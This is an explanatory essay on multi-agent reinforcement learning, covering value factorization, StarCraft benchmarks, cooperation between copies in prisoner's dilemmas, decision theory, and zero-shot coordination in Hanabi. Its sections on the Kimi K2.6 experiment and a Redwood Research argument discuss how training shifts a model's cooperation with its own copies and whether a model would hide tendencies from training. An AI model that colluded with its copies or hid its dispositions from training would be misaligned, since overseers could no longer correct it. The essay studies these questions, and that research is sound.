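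For example, suppose the highest scores add up to 8, and each agent's Aᵢ is 0 for the first action and −1 for the others. If only one agent takes a different action from the first, a weight of 20 gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, weights of 4 give 8 − 4 − 4 = 0, so these weights reproduce the whole table.

In the harder game, Wang and colleagues found that QPLEX, QTRAN and weighted QMIX all learned the best joint action, while VDN and QMIX did not. The training data covered all joint actions uniformly, so the experiment tested only what the methods can represent. It did not test whether agents would find the best joint action on their own, and a richer network helps little if they almost never try it.

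None of these methods removes the arbitrary choice in the aisle game. The additive fit gives every cell a value of 5, which makes left and right equally good for each robot. QMIX has two equally good fits. One gives "both left" a value of 10 and every other cell 3.33, and the other does the same for "both right", so training may settle on either side.

### How much StarCraft results show

Researchers compared these methods mainly on the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, or SMAC, a set of 14 battles in which each agent controls one unit. Wang and colleagues added three battles. QPLEX's median win rate, averaged over all 17, was at least 10 percentage points higher than any other method's. Weighted QMIX did about as well as QMIX overall, and QTRAN did worst despite its success in the small games. QTRAN enforces its consistency condition only through a penalty in training, so the agents' individual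 choices may not match the best joint action while they are still learning.

Agents could often win these battles while reacting little to events. *SMACv2* (Ellis, Cook and colleagues, 2022) trained agents whose only inputs were the time step and an agent identifier. These agents could learn a schedule, such as moving left at step 3 and attacking at step 10, but could not respond to teammates or enemies. Training still used the full state.

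These agents generally did worse than agents with normal observations, but the gap varied widely. With MAPPO, they did equally well in four of the battles that Ellis and colleagues highlight. With either MAPPO or QMIX, they failed to learn a good policy in only four battles. The units and starting positions were the same in every episode, so a fixed sequence of actions often worked.

Agents that follow a fixed sequence of actions can still be coordinating. Several units may learn during training to attack the same enemy at the same moment. But a high win rate doesn't show that the agents can adjust when a partner does something unexpected, because they may have learned only their parts in one plan.

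In SMACv2, the unit types and starting positions vary randomly between episodes, and units have more realistic sight and attack ranges. Agents that received only the time step and identifier could not learn a good policy in any of the new battles. Agents with normal observations won roughly half of the battles between equal teams and very few of the battles where 20 units faced 23.

The ranking of methods also changed. QMIX generally did best, although its final results were close to MAPPO's in most battles. MAPPO and IPPO were nearly identical, and QPLEX did worse than QMIX in several battles, especially with 20 units per side. Each method had only three training runs per battle, and MAPPO was still improving in some battles when training stopped.

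Even random starting positions don't make the agents depend much on what their teammates know, so Ellis and colleagues added a version in which only the first agent to see an enemy can observe it for the rest of the episode. They also removed a built-in signal that told agents which enemies were in range. With six agents against five enemies, QMIX and MAPPO came close to consistently winning some battles when every agent could see the enemies within its range, but did poorly when only the first observer could.

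### Hidden gifts

VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, MAPPO and IPPO all failed on a much smaller task. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards placed two agents, two locked doors and one key on a four-by-four grid. Each agent could see only the nine cells around it. An agent earned 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earned a further 1 once both doors were open. To earn that shared reward, the first agent to find the key had to open its own door and then drop the key for the other.

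The agents' interests did not conflict, because an agent no longer needed the key after opening its door. Credit assignment made the task difficult. An agent that found the key could not tell whether its partner had used and dropped it or had never touched it. The agent that dropped the key got no reward for doing so until its partner had found the key, reached the other door and opened it.

Malenfant and Richards tested nine methods, all with recurrent memory:

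- VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN, a variant of QMIX with more varied exploration;
- COMA, with its counterfactual baseline;
- MAPPO, IPPO and SAF, a method in which agents exchange information through a learned channel;
- a plain policy gradient, in which each agent had its own critic.

Each method had ten training runs of 10,000 episodes in 32 parallel copies of the task. All nine methods ended up opening both doors less often than agents acting at random. MAPPO, IPPO and SAF agents learned to open their own doors, but MAPPO and SAF agents almost never dropped the key. VDN, QMIX, QTRAN and MAVEN agents stopped dropping it, and the first three also lost most of their individual rewards. Dropping the key before opening the door is a mistake, so agents may have learned to avoid dropping it before they discovered when it is useful.

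In a second experiment, Malenfant and Richards gave the agents extra inputs showing whether their door was open and whether they held the key. COMA, MAPPO, QMIX and the plain policy gradient all still did worse than random agents.

Giving each agent a much simpler input, its own last action, finally helped. With it, the plain policy gradient learned to open both doors far more often than random agents did, while COMA, MAPPO and QMIX still failed. Malenfant and Richards suggest that the agent's memory could now record that it had dropped the key, which let training connect this action with the later reward. Giving the agents their last eight actions worked about as well as giving them one, but shuffling their order reduced success almost to zero.

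Results with the plain policy gradient still varied a lot during training. Malenfant and Richards reduced this variation by adding a term to the update. The term is the gradient for the shared reward alone, divided by the log-probability of the agent's final action. The original version uses the partner's policy, but a "self-correction" version uses only the agent's own and gave the steadiest results. Reversing the sign of the self-correction term made agents compete for the key and open both doors less often. The derivation of the term assumes that the episode succeeded and that the two agents' policies are statistically independent, so the experiments support the term better than the theory does. Using the term also requires the designer to separate the shared reward from the individual ones.

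The plain policy-gradient agents succeeded much less often with only the shared reward than with both shared and individual rewards, and they never succeeded with only individual rewards. Rewarding agents for dropping the key at the right moment sped up learning, but penalizing them for holding it after opening the door led them to avoid the key entirely, much like the predators that ran from their prey.

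The plain policy gradient outperformed more elaborate methods in this task, but this does not show that it is better in general. VDN, QMIX and QTRAN are all forms of Q-learning, and a standard Q-learning agent opened its door less than half the time even when alone with one key and one door. The three methods may therefore have failed because Q-learning struggles with rare, delayed rewards, not because of how they split the team's value. This would not explain the results of MAPPO and IPPO, which do not use Q-learning. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the clipped update is the cause, but they did not establish this.

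## How agents trained this way treat their copies

The agents so far have shared a reward, and often their weights as well. To find out which of the two makes them cooperate, take a game in which each agent's own payoff conflicts with the pair's total. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
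|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q, A's expected payoff is

$$pq-p(1-q)+2(1-p)q=2q-p.$$

Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, whatever the partner does. Unlike the robots in the aisle, these agents have no coordination problem, because the best action for the pair does not depend on the partner's choice. The game tests only whether an agent aims for what is good for the team.

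### The same weights under two rewards

Suppose A and B run the same network, so p and q are always equal. With per-agent rewards, the pooled update multiplies the terms for each copy's actions by that copy's own payoff. The terms for A therefore give the derivative of A's payoff, 2q − p, with respect to p while q is held fixed, which is −1. The terms for B also give −1, so the updates lower the shared probability until it reaches zero.

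When p = q, each copy earns p on average. Each of these updates therefore lowers what both copies earn, and they end up with 0 each.

Now give both copies the team reward, which is the sum of their payoffs:

$$(2q-p)+(2p-q)=p+q.$$

Raising either copy's probability of cooperating now raises the reward at a rate of 1, so the shared policy learns to cooperate and each copy earns 1. If its partner cooperates 90% of the time, an agent averages 0.8 by cooperating and 1.8 by defecting, but the pair's total averages 1.9 if the agent cooperates and 0.9 if it defects.

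Training would push two separate networks in the same directions, since neither calculation depends on whether the agents share parameters. Sharing parameters only guarantees that both agents learn the same policy.

Better credit assignment makes a reward easier to learn from, but it doesn't change which action the reward favours. Under a team reward, if the default action is to defect, the difference reward is 1 for cooperating and 0 for defecting. With a counterfactual baseline, cooperating has an advantage of 1 − p and defecting has an advantage of −p, where p is the agent's probability of cooperating. If a designer applies the same baseline to the per-agent reward, the signs reverse and defecting has the higher advantage.

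Cooperation learned from a team reward is also unconditional. The pair's total reward rises with p for every value of q, so the agent learns to cooperate even with a partner that always defects, earning −1 while the partner earns 2.

### Differentiating through a mirrored partner

Copies can also learn to cooperate from their own payoffs if the update accounts for the partner changing too. Setting q = p before differentiating turns the payoff 2q − p into p, which has a slope of +1, whereas differentiating with q held fixed gives a slope of −1.

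Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, proved that the first calculation is equivalent to self-play with a shared reward in any symmetric two-player game. The proof has four steps:

1. Both players' actions come from the same weights θ, so the log-probability of an episode contains terms for both. If a and b are the players' actions, and s and o are the state from each player's point of view, the gradient of player 1's expected return is

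$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb E[R^1]=\mathbb E\Big[R^1\sum_t\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(b_t\mid o_t)\big)\Big].$$

2. Swapping the players leaves the probability of an episode unchanged and exchanges their returns, so 𝔼[R¹] = 𝔼[R²].
3. Player 1's expected return therefore equals half of 𝔼[R¹ + R²] for every θ, and the two gradients must be equal as well.
4. The gradient of 𝔼[R¹ + R²] is the pooled update for a team reward of R¹ + R². The mirrored update is half of it, so it points in the same direction.

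In the prisoner's dilemma, the team reward gives a slope of 1 + 1 = 2, and the mirrored partner gives a slope of 1. The ordinary per-agent update leaves out the terms that multiply one copy's payoff by the gradient for the other copy's action. For each copy, these terms add 2 to the slope, changing it from −1 to +1.

The proof requires that both players are equally likely to start in any given position. In a zero-sum game, the mirrored update is always zero because R¹ + R² = 0.

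Aghajohari and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without being exploited, which a team reward alone does not produce. They trained an agent on its own payoff against an opponent that approximates the best response to it, and added the mirrored update. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, these agents learned tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the partner's last move. Agents trained without the mirrored update also learned to repeat the partner's last move, but they started by defecting, so two copies would defect in every round.

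The mirrored update had a similar effect in the Coin Game, where a player can gain by taking the other's coins. Copies trained with it scored 0.33 against each other, close to the 0.34 that two players score if they always cooperate. Aghajohari and colleagues report that agents trained without it exploited their opponents and did not cooperate with their own copies.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

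Philosophers have long disagreed about what a rational agent should do in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by its effects, holding fixed everything the action cannot influence. A's choice does not affect B's, so A earns one more point by defecting, whatever B does, and CDT therefore recommends defecting.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by the outcome to expect, given that the agent has taken it. If A cooperates, that is evidence that its copy cooperates as well. With these payoffs, EDT recommends cooperating when

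$$P(\text{B cooperates}\mid\text{A cooperates})-P(\text{B cooperates}\mid\text{A defects})>\tfrac12.$$

If the copies are certain to choose alike, the difference is 1 and A should cooperate. But suppose A knows that its weights make it cooperate exactly 70% of the time and that each copy makes its own random draw. A's choice then gives no evidence about B's, the difference is 0, and EDT recommends defecting. If A considers every cooperation rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, the difference is only 1/3, so EDT still recommends defecting. Sharing weights is therefore not enough to make EDT recommend cooperation.

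A third option is functional decision theory (FDT), in which the agent chooses whichever output of its decision procedure would have the best results, given that a copy runs the same procedure.

### Kimi K2.6 against itself

In August 2026, researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on prisoner's dilemmas against itself and tested whether its views on decision theory changed. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes the experiment.

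The researchers wrote 32 prompts, each describing a single game against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. In one, two stallholders each decide whether to keep the standard price or slash it. In another, the model writes a haiku, and the payoff depends on whether each haiku mentions a river. The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" and "decision theory", but the model still reliably recognized the game. Half of the prompts used the payoffs above, while the rest gave a lone defector a payoff of 10 instead of 2.

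Each training step worked as follows:

1. The model answered every prompt 16 times.
2. The researchers scored each answer by its average payoff against the other 15 answers to the same prompt.
3. They subtracted the group's average score, then made answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

Suppose 12 of the 16 answers cooperate in a game with the standard payoffs. Each cooperating answer scores (11 − 4)/15 = 0.47, and each defecting answer scores 24/15 = 1.6. After subtracting the group average of 0.75, cooperating answers get −0.28 and defecting answers get +0.85. Defectors score 17/15, or about 1.13, more than cooperators in every mixed group. If all 16 answers make the same choice, each score equals the average, so every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

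Cooperation collapsed over 70 steps of training, by which point the policy had stopped changing. According to one commenter, the average reward fell from 0.95 before training to 0.001 afterwards.

The model's written reasoning also changed. In a sample answer from the first step of the stallholder game, the model weighed both options at length and held its price, reasoning that an identical instance would do the same. It reached the same conclusion in an answer from step 35. In the sample answer from step 70, it still noted that the other vendor was a copy, but reasoned that slashing the price was better whatever the copy did and that both would see this.

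The researchers then asked the model 1,000 times which decision theory is correct. It named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also used DTBench, a set of questions about decision theory that includes 130 on a model's attitudes. On these, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way.

The effect spread well beyond the games used in training. Only 3 of the 24 answers concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved someone who predicts the agent's choice, 8 involved several parties and 3 involved stag hunts, in which cooperating is worthwhile only if others cooperate too. The benchmark provides little evidence about abstract questions, since 3 abstract answers moved toward causal decision theory (CDT) and 2 away from it. The evidence for a change in the model's general views comes mainly from the open question.

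Those views also depended on the wording of the question. Before training, the model never agreed that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational. Afterwards, it agreed in 18 of 20 attempts. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong, a forum whose users mostly favour cooperation in such cases, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, the model answered "no" every time, before and after training.

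The researchers present this as showing that the effect is possible. They expect the pressure toward CDT to be weaker and noisier in realistic training, where the games are less obvious, and they have no estimate of its size there. Two stronger models they tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each named FDT in all 100 attempts. A developer of DTBench took this as a sign that AI companies do not yet do much training that would favour CDT.

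### Newcomb's problem and ratifiable policies

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) had already given a theoretical reason to expect defection. It studies environments that respond to the agent's policy as well as its actions. For example, if a self-driving car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, other drivers treat it the same every day, and careful driving looks worthwhile. But if people know that this type of car is always careful, they may cut it off more often, which reduces the benefit.

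The standard example is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take one closed box or take that box and a second one with a small prize. A predictor has put a large prize in the closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows the agent's policy but not its random draws. If p is the probability of taking one box, the expected rewards are

$$\text{one box: }10p,\qquad \text{both boxes: }10p+5.$$

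Taking both boxes earns 5 more under any fixed policy, but a policy of always taking one box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, multiplied by five and then increased by five, with the predictor's response replacing the partner's choice.

Bell and colleagues call a policy ratifiable if it takes only actions that are optimal given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner, such as a Q-learning agent, can converge only to a ratifiable policy. If the policy converges, the learner's estimates converge to the values of the actions under that policy. Because the learner increasingly picks the action with the highest estimate, it then abandons any action that is worse than another. The proof assumes that the estimates become accurate and that random exploration fades.

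In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is the only ratifiable policy, so the learner can't settle on the better policy of taking one box. In a symmetric game against a copy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when both copies following it is a Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection.

Some learners never settle on a policy. If an agent does best by being where a predictor does not expect it, the only ratifiable policy is an even coin toss. An agent that always takes its highest-valued action, apart from occasional exploration, cannot follow that policy. The two-taxi problem has the same structure, so a Q-learning network that controls both taxis without identifiers would keep switching which action it values most.

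The theorem doesn't directly cover Kimi K2.6, because the researchers used a policy gradient, which Bell and colleagues left to future work. The calculation with p and q covers this case for the prisoner's dilemma. All 16 answers in a group come from the same weights, so when the algorithm compares them, the partner's cooperation rate is the same for answers that cooperate and answers that defect. The algorithm is therefore in the same position as the agent that knows its own cooperation rate exactly, which should defect even according to EDT.

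A team reward changes which policies are ratifiable. Both copies receive the same reward, and a theorem by Emmons and colleagues implies that the best shared policy in such a game is always a Nash equilibrium. Training can therefore settle on that policy, although it may still settle on a worse equilibrium. The update still holds the partner fixed, and causal decision theory (CDT) recommends cooperating because cooperation causes the total reward to rise. Copies that cooperate after training on a team reward may therefore be following CDT.

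### A failed training run or the expected result?

One commenter on the Kimi experiment argued that the algorithm must be badly broken, because reinforcement learning exists to raise the reward and the average reward fell almost to zero. Others, including the researchers, replied that the algorithm had done what theory predicts. It improves a policy against fixed partners, and by that measure the model improved. Against a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, the final policy earns about 1.8, while a policy that also cooperates 90% of the time earns 0.9.

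Both sides are partly right, because they are measuring different things. The algorithm had no bug, but it optimized the wrong quantity for a model that will mostly interact with its own copies.

Training would favour defection even without subtracting the group average, because cooperating lowers an answer's raw score by 1. Using raw scores would only make training noisier. The subtraction does make a group that always cooperates look the same as one that always defects. It also increases the reduction from cooperating slightly, to 17/16, because cooperating raises the other answers' scores.

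The researchers suggested rewarding the pair's total instead, which they believe AI companies probably already do when they train teams of agents. They did not run that version. In the 16 games with the standard payoffs, it should reverse the result. In the other 16, a lone defector and its victim earn 9 together, while two cooperators earn only 2. If both copies cooperate with probability p, each earns on average

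$$p^2+(10-1)\,p(1-p)=9p-8p^2,$$

which is highest at p = 9/16, where it is about 2.5. A team reward would therefore teach the copies to cooperate only about 56% of the time in these games. As with the taxis, they would do best if one cooperated and the other defected, but they have no identifier to tell them apart.

It is less clear whether a team reward would also reverse the change in the model's views. One commenter expected that it would, because a model that finds itself cooperating with copies would come to favour theories that recommend cooperation. Another thought companies could get good teamwork in other ways, such as by teaching a model to consider what its developer would want. The theory does not settle this, because a model trained on the team's total reward can justify cooperation on causal grounds.

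Selecting among whole models can also change the outcome. Suppose one model cooperates 30% of the time and another 70%. If each plays against its own copy, they earn 0.3 and 0.7, so selection favours the more cooperative model. If they play against each other, the first earns 2 × 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.1 and the second earns −0.1, which favours the less cooperative model.

Evolution strategies make random changes to a model's weights and keep the changes that score well. They would favour cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if both players always received the same change. In a symmetric game, these shared changes push the policy in the same direction as the mirrored update, and therefore as a team reward. Bell and colleagues note that in earlier work, learners that assign values to whole policies settled on the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning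 Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly.

The choice of judge can also affect whether a model learns to cooperate with its copies. Oesterheld (2019) studied agents that seek a high score from an overseer, and distinguished the agent's decision theory from the one the overseer uses to compute the score. Suppose an AI judge learns that a model cooperated and infers that the model's copy probably did the same. The judge would give cooperation a high score, and ordinary training would reinforce it. This could not happen with Kimi, because its scores came straight from the payoff table.

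Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, argues that a model that seeks reward on the current episode is likely to generalize to causal decision theory. If such a model gives up reward in its own episode to benefit instances in other episodes, training removes that tendency. The model also has no reason to protect the tendency by hiding it, because its goals don't extend past the episode.

The Kimi researchers propose a defence that would work without changing the reward. A model could choose the policy it would want all its instances to follow, and follow it. In the standard game it would always cooperate, so training would have no defecting answers to reinforce. But if a lone defector earned 4, the best common policy would be to cooperate 75% of the time. A model that can't randomize reliably would drift away from this rate, and training would again reinforce defection. The researchers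 suggest giving the model an outside source of random numbers, but they have not tested any of these ideas.

### Exploration in a population of copies

Occasional defection also matters in much simpler agents. In *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Weng and Lee (2026) placed 900 agents on a grid, all controlled by one Q-learning network. At every step, each agent received its own last action and those of its four neighbours as input, then chose one action for its prisoner's dilemma games with all four. Although the paper refers to cooperative settings, each agent's reward was the average of its own four payoffs.

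Mutual cooperation paid 1 and mutual defection 0. A lone defector earned 1 + D and its victim −D, which gives an expected payoff of

$$(1+D)\,q-D\,p.$$

Cooperating therefore lowers an agent's payoff by D, which Weng and Lee varied from 0.1 to 0.4. At D = 1, this would be the game at the start of the section. The agents explored by choosing actions at random, with the higher-valued action more likely, and a temperature setting controlled how random the choices were. The temperature fell during 95,000 steps of training, after which Weng and Lee measured cooperation for 5,000 steps with learning turned off. They repeated each condition with 30 random seeds.

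With little exploration, most agents cooperated even though defecting gave a higher reward in each round. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration or D increased. The network's value estimates for the two actions also moved closer together until they were nearly equal.

The cooperation at low exploration is consistent with the one-shot calculation. These agents played the same neighbours repeatedly and could respond to their last moves, so an agent that defected might lose its neighbours' cooperation later. Exploration makes past moves a poorer guide to what a neighbour will do next, which may be why it undermines this kind of cooperation.

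Weng and Lee attribute the drop in cooperation to the shared network's inability to track the changing conditions. When they added the current temperature and the progress of training to its input, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding only the temperature did not prevent the drop, and at high exploration it made the agents less cooperative than before.

Weng and Lee also divided the agents at random into ten groups, each with its own network. As exploration increased, the level of D that these agents could tolerate before cooperation collapsed fell at first, then partly recovered. Weng and Lee conclude that sharing one network across the whole population contributes to the collapse. But the grouped agents cooperated much less to begin with. They set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for the grouped agents and 55% for the fully shared network, so the comparison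 doesn't show that separate networks make agents more cooperative.

In the grouped version, only about one neighbour in ten ran the same network, and each network learned from a tenth of the data. Either difference could explain the low starting level, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents cooperate more readily with copies. It also doesn't show whether exploration would undermine cooperation under a team reward.

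### Cooperating with similar partners

Agents with per-agent rewards can also cooperate in a single round if they can tell how similar they are. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023) studies agents that, before they choose, receive a single number that noisily measures how much their policy differs from their partner's.

Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Each agent has a threshold and cooperates only if the gap between the two thresholds, plus uniform random noise between 0 and 1, is no higher than its own threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the agents always cooperate. If one agent lowers its threshold to 0.9, the gap rises to 0.1. That agent then defects 20% of the time, which raises its average payoff by 0.2, but its partner defects 10% of the time, which lowers the first agent's average payoff by 0.3. Neither agent gains by changing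 its threshold alone, so mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium.

If the partner receives only 2, as in the game at the start of the section, the saving and the loss are equal. Cooperation is still an equilibrium, but an agent would do equally well by defecting.

The researchers tested this with neural networks in a more complex prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating and defecting each meant approximating a different mathematical function. They first trained each network to do well against an exact copy of itself and against random networks. Then they paired two separately pretrained networks, which took turns improving their own payoffs. In 26 of 28 runs, the pair reached a partly cooperative equilibrium. The average payoff over all runs was −2.77, on a scale where mutual cooperation earns −1 and mutual defection earns −5. In 26 runs without pretraining, the networks generally ended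 in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26.

The pretraining against copies probably matters because, as Aghajohari and colleagues argue, improving a policy against its own copy amounts to sharing the reward. The later training, which used only per-agent rewards, removed only some of the cooperation because a network that defected more also looked less similar to its partner.

### Telling the explanations apart

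Two copies that cooperate may do so because training rewarded them for their partner's payoff, because they reason that copies choose alike, or because they respond to a sign of similarity. Their behaviour in the ordinary game looks the same in all three cases. It would differ if the game changed:

| Change to the game | Rewarded for partner's payoff | Reasons that copies choose alike | Responds to similarity |
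|---|---|---|---|
| The partner is a program that always defects | cooperates | defects | defects |
| The partner's points no longer count | defects | cooperates | cooperates |
| The agent first learns that its copy has cooperated | cooperates | defects under EDT | cooperates |
| A false reading shows that a known copy is very different | cooperates | cooperates if it disbelieves the reading | defects |

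Once an agent knows what its copy chose, its own choice is no longer evidence about the copy's, so evidential decision theory recommends defecting. Functional decision theory may still recommend cooperating, because the copy's earlier choice came from the same procedure as the agent's own. An agent that responds only to a measure of how similar the copy is to itself would keep cooperating, since that measure has not changed.

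These predictions apply to agents that understand the change. A language model can be told that its partner's points no longer count, but a small network trained on a single game has no input for this information and may keep cooperating as it did in training. To test such a network, researchers would first have to train it on games in which the partners, payoffs and similarity readings vary.

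## Why self-play produces conventions that strangers do not share

Two robots with the same goal can still block each other in an aisle. Self-play makes this likely when a robot is paired with a stranger, meaning an agent from a separate training run.

### How an arbitrary choice becomes fixed

Suppose robot B keeps left with probability q. Robot A then earns 10q on average by keeping left and 10(1 − q) by keeping right, a difference of

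$$20\,\big(q-\tfrac12\big).$$

At the start of training, q is close to ½ and neither side is better. But the starting weights and the first episodes are random, so q might be 0.52. Keeping left then earns A 0.4 more than keeping right, and the update makes A keep left more often. This makes keeping left better for B too, and the small advantage grows until both robots always keep left. If q had started at 0.48, both would have ended up keeping right.

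The self-play score is 10 either way, so it cannot penalize the arbitrary choice, because the partner in every training episode has adapted to it. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots that learn through self-play to swerve left or right. When two robots from different training runs meet, they crash half the time.

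Longer tasks can involve many such choices. If a task has ten independent two-way choices and each run settles them at random, two runs have a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

### Why competitive games are different

Self-play became known for its success in chess, Go and poker. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and optimal policies are interchangeable, a result that Treutlein and colleagues trace to John Nash in 1951. Suppose one training run finds the equilibrium (x, y) and another finds (x′, y′). Policy x guarantees the first player at least v, the value of the game, against any opponent, and policy y′ holds any first player to at most v. If x plays against y′, the first player therefore gets exactly v, and neither player needs to know which equilibrium the other learned.

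An opponent's mistakes also do an agent no harm in zero-sum games. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, give a small zero-sum example in which an agent expects to earn 3 but gets 7 because its opponent errs. In their common-payoff example, the agent expects to earn 8, but its partner's mistake leaves both with 1.

### The lever game

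*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players each pull one lever without communicating. If they pull the same lever, the team earns that lever's reward; otherwise it earns nothing. The levers have no labels, so only their rewards distinguish them.

If every lever pays 1, two strangers can only guess, and they match one time in ten. Their expected reward is 0.1. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 instead. The strangers have two sensible plans:

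$$\text{guess among the other nine: }\tfrac19\times 1\approx 0.11,\qquad \text{pull the odd one out: }1\times 0.9=0.9.$$

The 0.9 lever is the only one that both players can single out, so it is by far the best choice for two strangers who reason alike. Self-play agents that reach the highest possible score never choose it, because they can earn 1 by settling on any other lever with their training partners. In the experiment, self-play agents earned 1 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with agents from other runs.

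The 0.9 lever is a poor choice, however, if the stranger comes from ordinary self-play and never pulls it. Suppose a share f of strangers pulls the 0.9 lever and the rest are spread evenly over the other nine. Pulling it is then better if

$$0.9f>\frac{1-f}{9},$$

which holds once f exceeds about 11%. A good policy for meeting strangers therefore depends on how those strangers trained.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

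To test whether separately trained agents are compatible, researchers run the same training method several times with different random seeds and pair the resulting agents. The scores form a cross-play matrix, which *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) defines formally. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the average score when the agent from run *i* takes the first position and the agent from run *j* takes the second. Diagonal entries are self-play scores, and the rest are cross-play scores.

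Four training runs in the aisle game might give this matrix:

| | Run 1 (left) | Run 2 (left) | Run 3 (left) | Run 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Run 1 (left)** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Run 2 (left)** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Run 3 (left)** | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| **Run 4 (right)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The average self-play score is 10 and the average cross-play score is 5, although no pair scores 5. The block of tens shows that the first three runs share a convention. If every run had its own convention, only the diagonal would be high. If an agent's row and column are low even on the diagonal, the agent plays badly with everyone, including its own training partner.

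Weak agents can make a training method seem to produce less compatible partners than it does. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of 22 versions of a training program because their self-play scores were too low. In one version that passed, three of the eight runs still produced noticeably weaker agents. If all eight agents play one another, those three take part in 18 of the 28 pairings.

Pairing agents that differ only in their random seed might be too easy a test, because a real stranger would probably come from a different developer with different code. Wolski and colleagues checked this by varying details such as the number of layers and the learning-rate schedule. Agents from the same version of the program averaged 4.89 points together, and agents from different versions averaged 4.85. The comparison covers one game and one training method, Other-Play, which discourages conventions based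 on arbitrary labels. Ordinary self-play might be more sensitive to these differences.

### Hanabi and private codes

Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, in which two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one per colour, each running from 1 to 5. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5, which makes 50 cards. Players hold four or five cards and see everyone's hand except their own. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

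- *Hint:* name a colour or a rank, and point out every matching card in another player's hand. There must be at least one. This uses up one of the team's eight information tokens.
- *Discard:* throw away a card, draw a new one and recover a token.
- *Play:* put down a card. If it is the next one in its colour's stack, it stays there and earns a point. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.

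The maximum score in Hanabi is 25. Under the published rules, a team that loses all three lives scores zero, although some researchers count the cards it had already played.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell players both the colour and the rank of the 25 cards they need to play, so good players also infer why a partner chose a particular hint. If a teammate points out a single red card, it is probably playable, since the teammate would otherwise have little reason to mention it.

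Agents that train together can learn any of a large number of codes for their hints. In a two-player game there are ten possible hints, and the partner can play or discard each of its five cards, which gives ten possible actions. There are 10!, or about 3.6 million, ways to assign a different action to each hint. None of these codes is always usable, because a hint must match a card, but many would work well enough for two agents that learned the same one.

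Even simple conventions can differ between agents. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained agents called Rank Bot and Color Bot. If the red stack has reached 2 and the partner has just drawn the red 3, Rank Bot normally hints "3", while Color Bot normally hints "red". Both conventions are easy to learn, but a partner used to one may not understand the other.

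### Early results in Hanabi and Overcooked

Bard and colleagues trained Hanabi agents with one shared network and an agent identifier for each player. They then paired agents from the ten best of 50 two-player runs with one another. Every agent averaged at least 20 points with its own training partner, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, sometimes to almost zero. One agent had learned to use colour hints to mark its partner's fourth card as safe to discard. Another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

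A second learning algorithm, Rainbow, arrived at nearly the same strategy in every run, so self-play does not always produce incompatible agents. Bard and colleagues suggest that Rainbow's very short memory left it fewer possible strategies, and that heavy early exploration gave its runs similar starting points. In two-player self-play, Rainbow agents averaged 20.6 points, compared with 22.7 for the other method.

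Hu and colleagues found an even larger drop in agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), then the leading reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. They trained twelve agents, using four network designs with three seeds each, and had each pair play 10,000 games. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with the others. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard the first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play the second". They failed to coordinate even though both had learned to maximize the team's score.

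A small change to training, having the agents also predict whether each of their cards was playable, raised their average cross-play score by about 15 points, to 17.65. Their average self-play score barely changed, from 23.97 to 24.09. Methods with similar self-play scores can therefore produce agents that differ greatly in how well they play with strangers.

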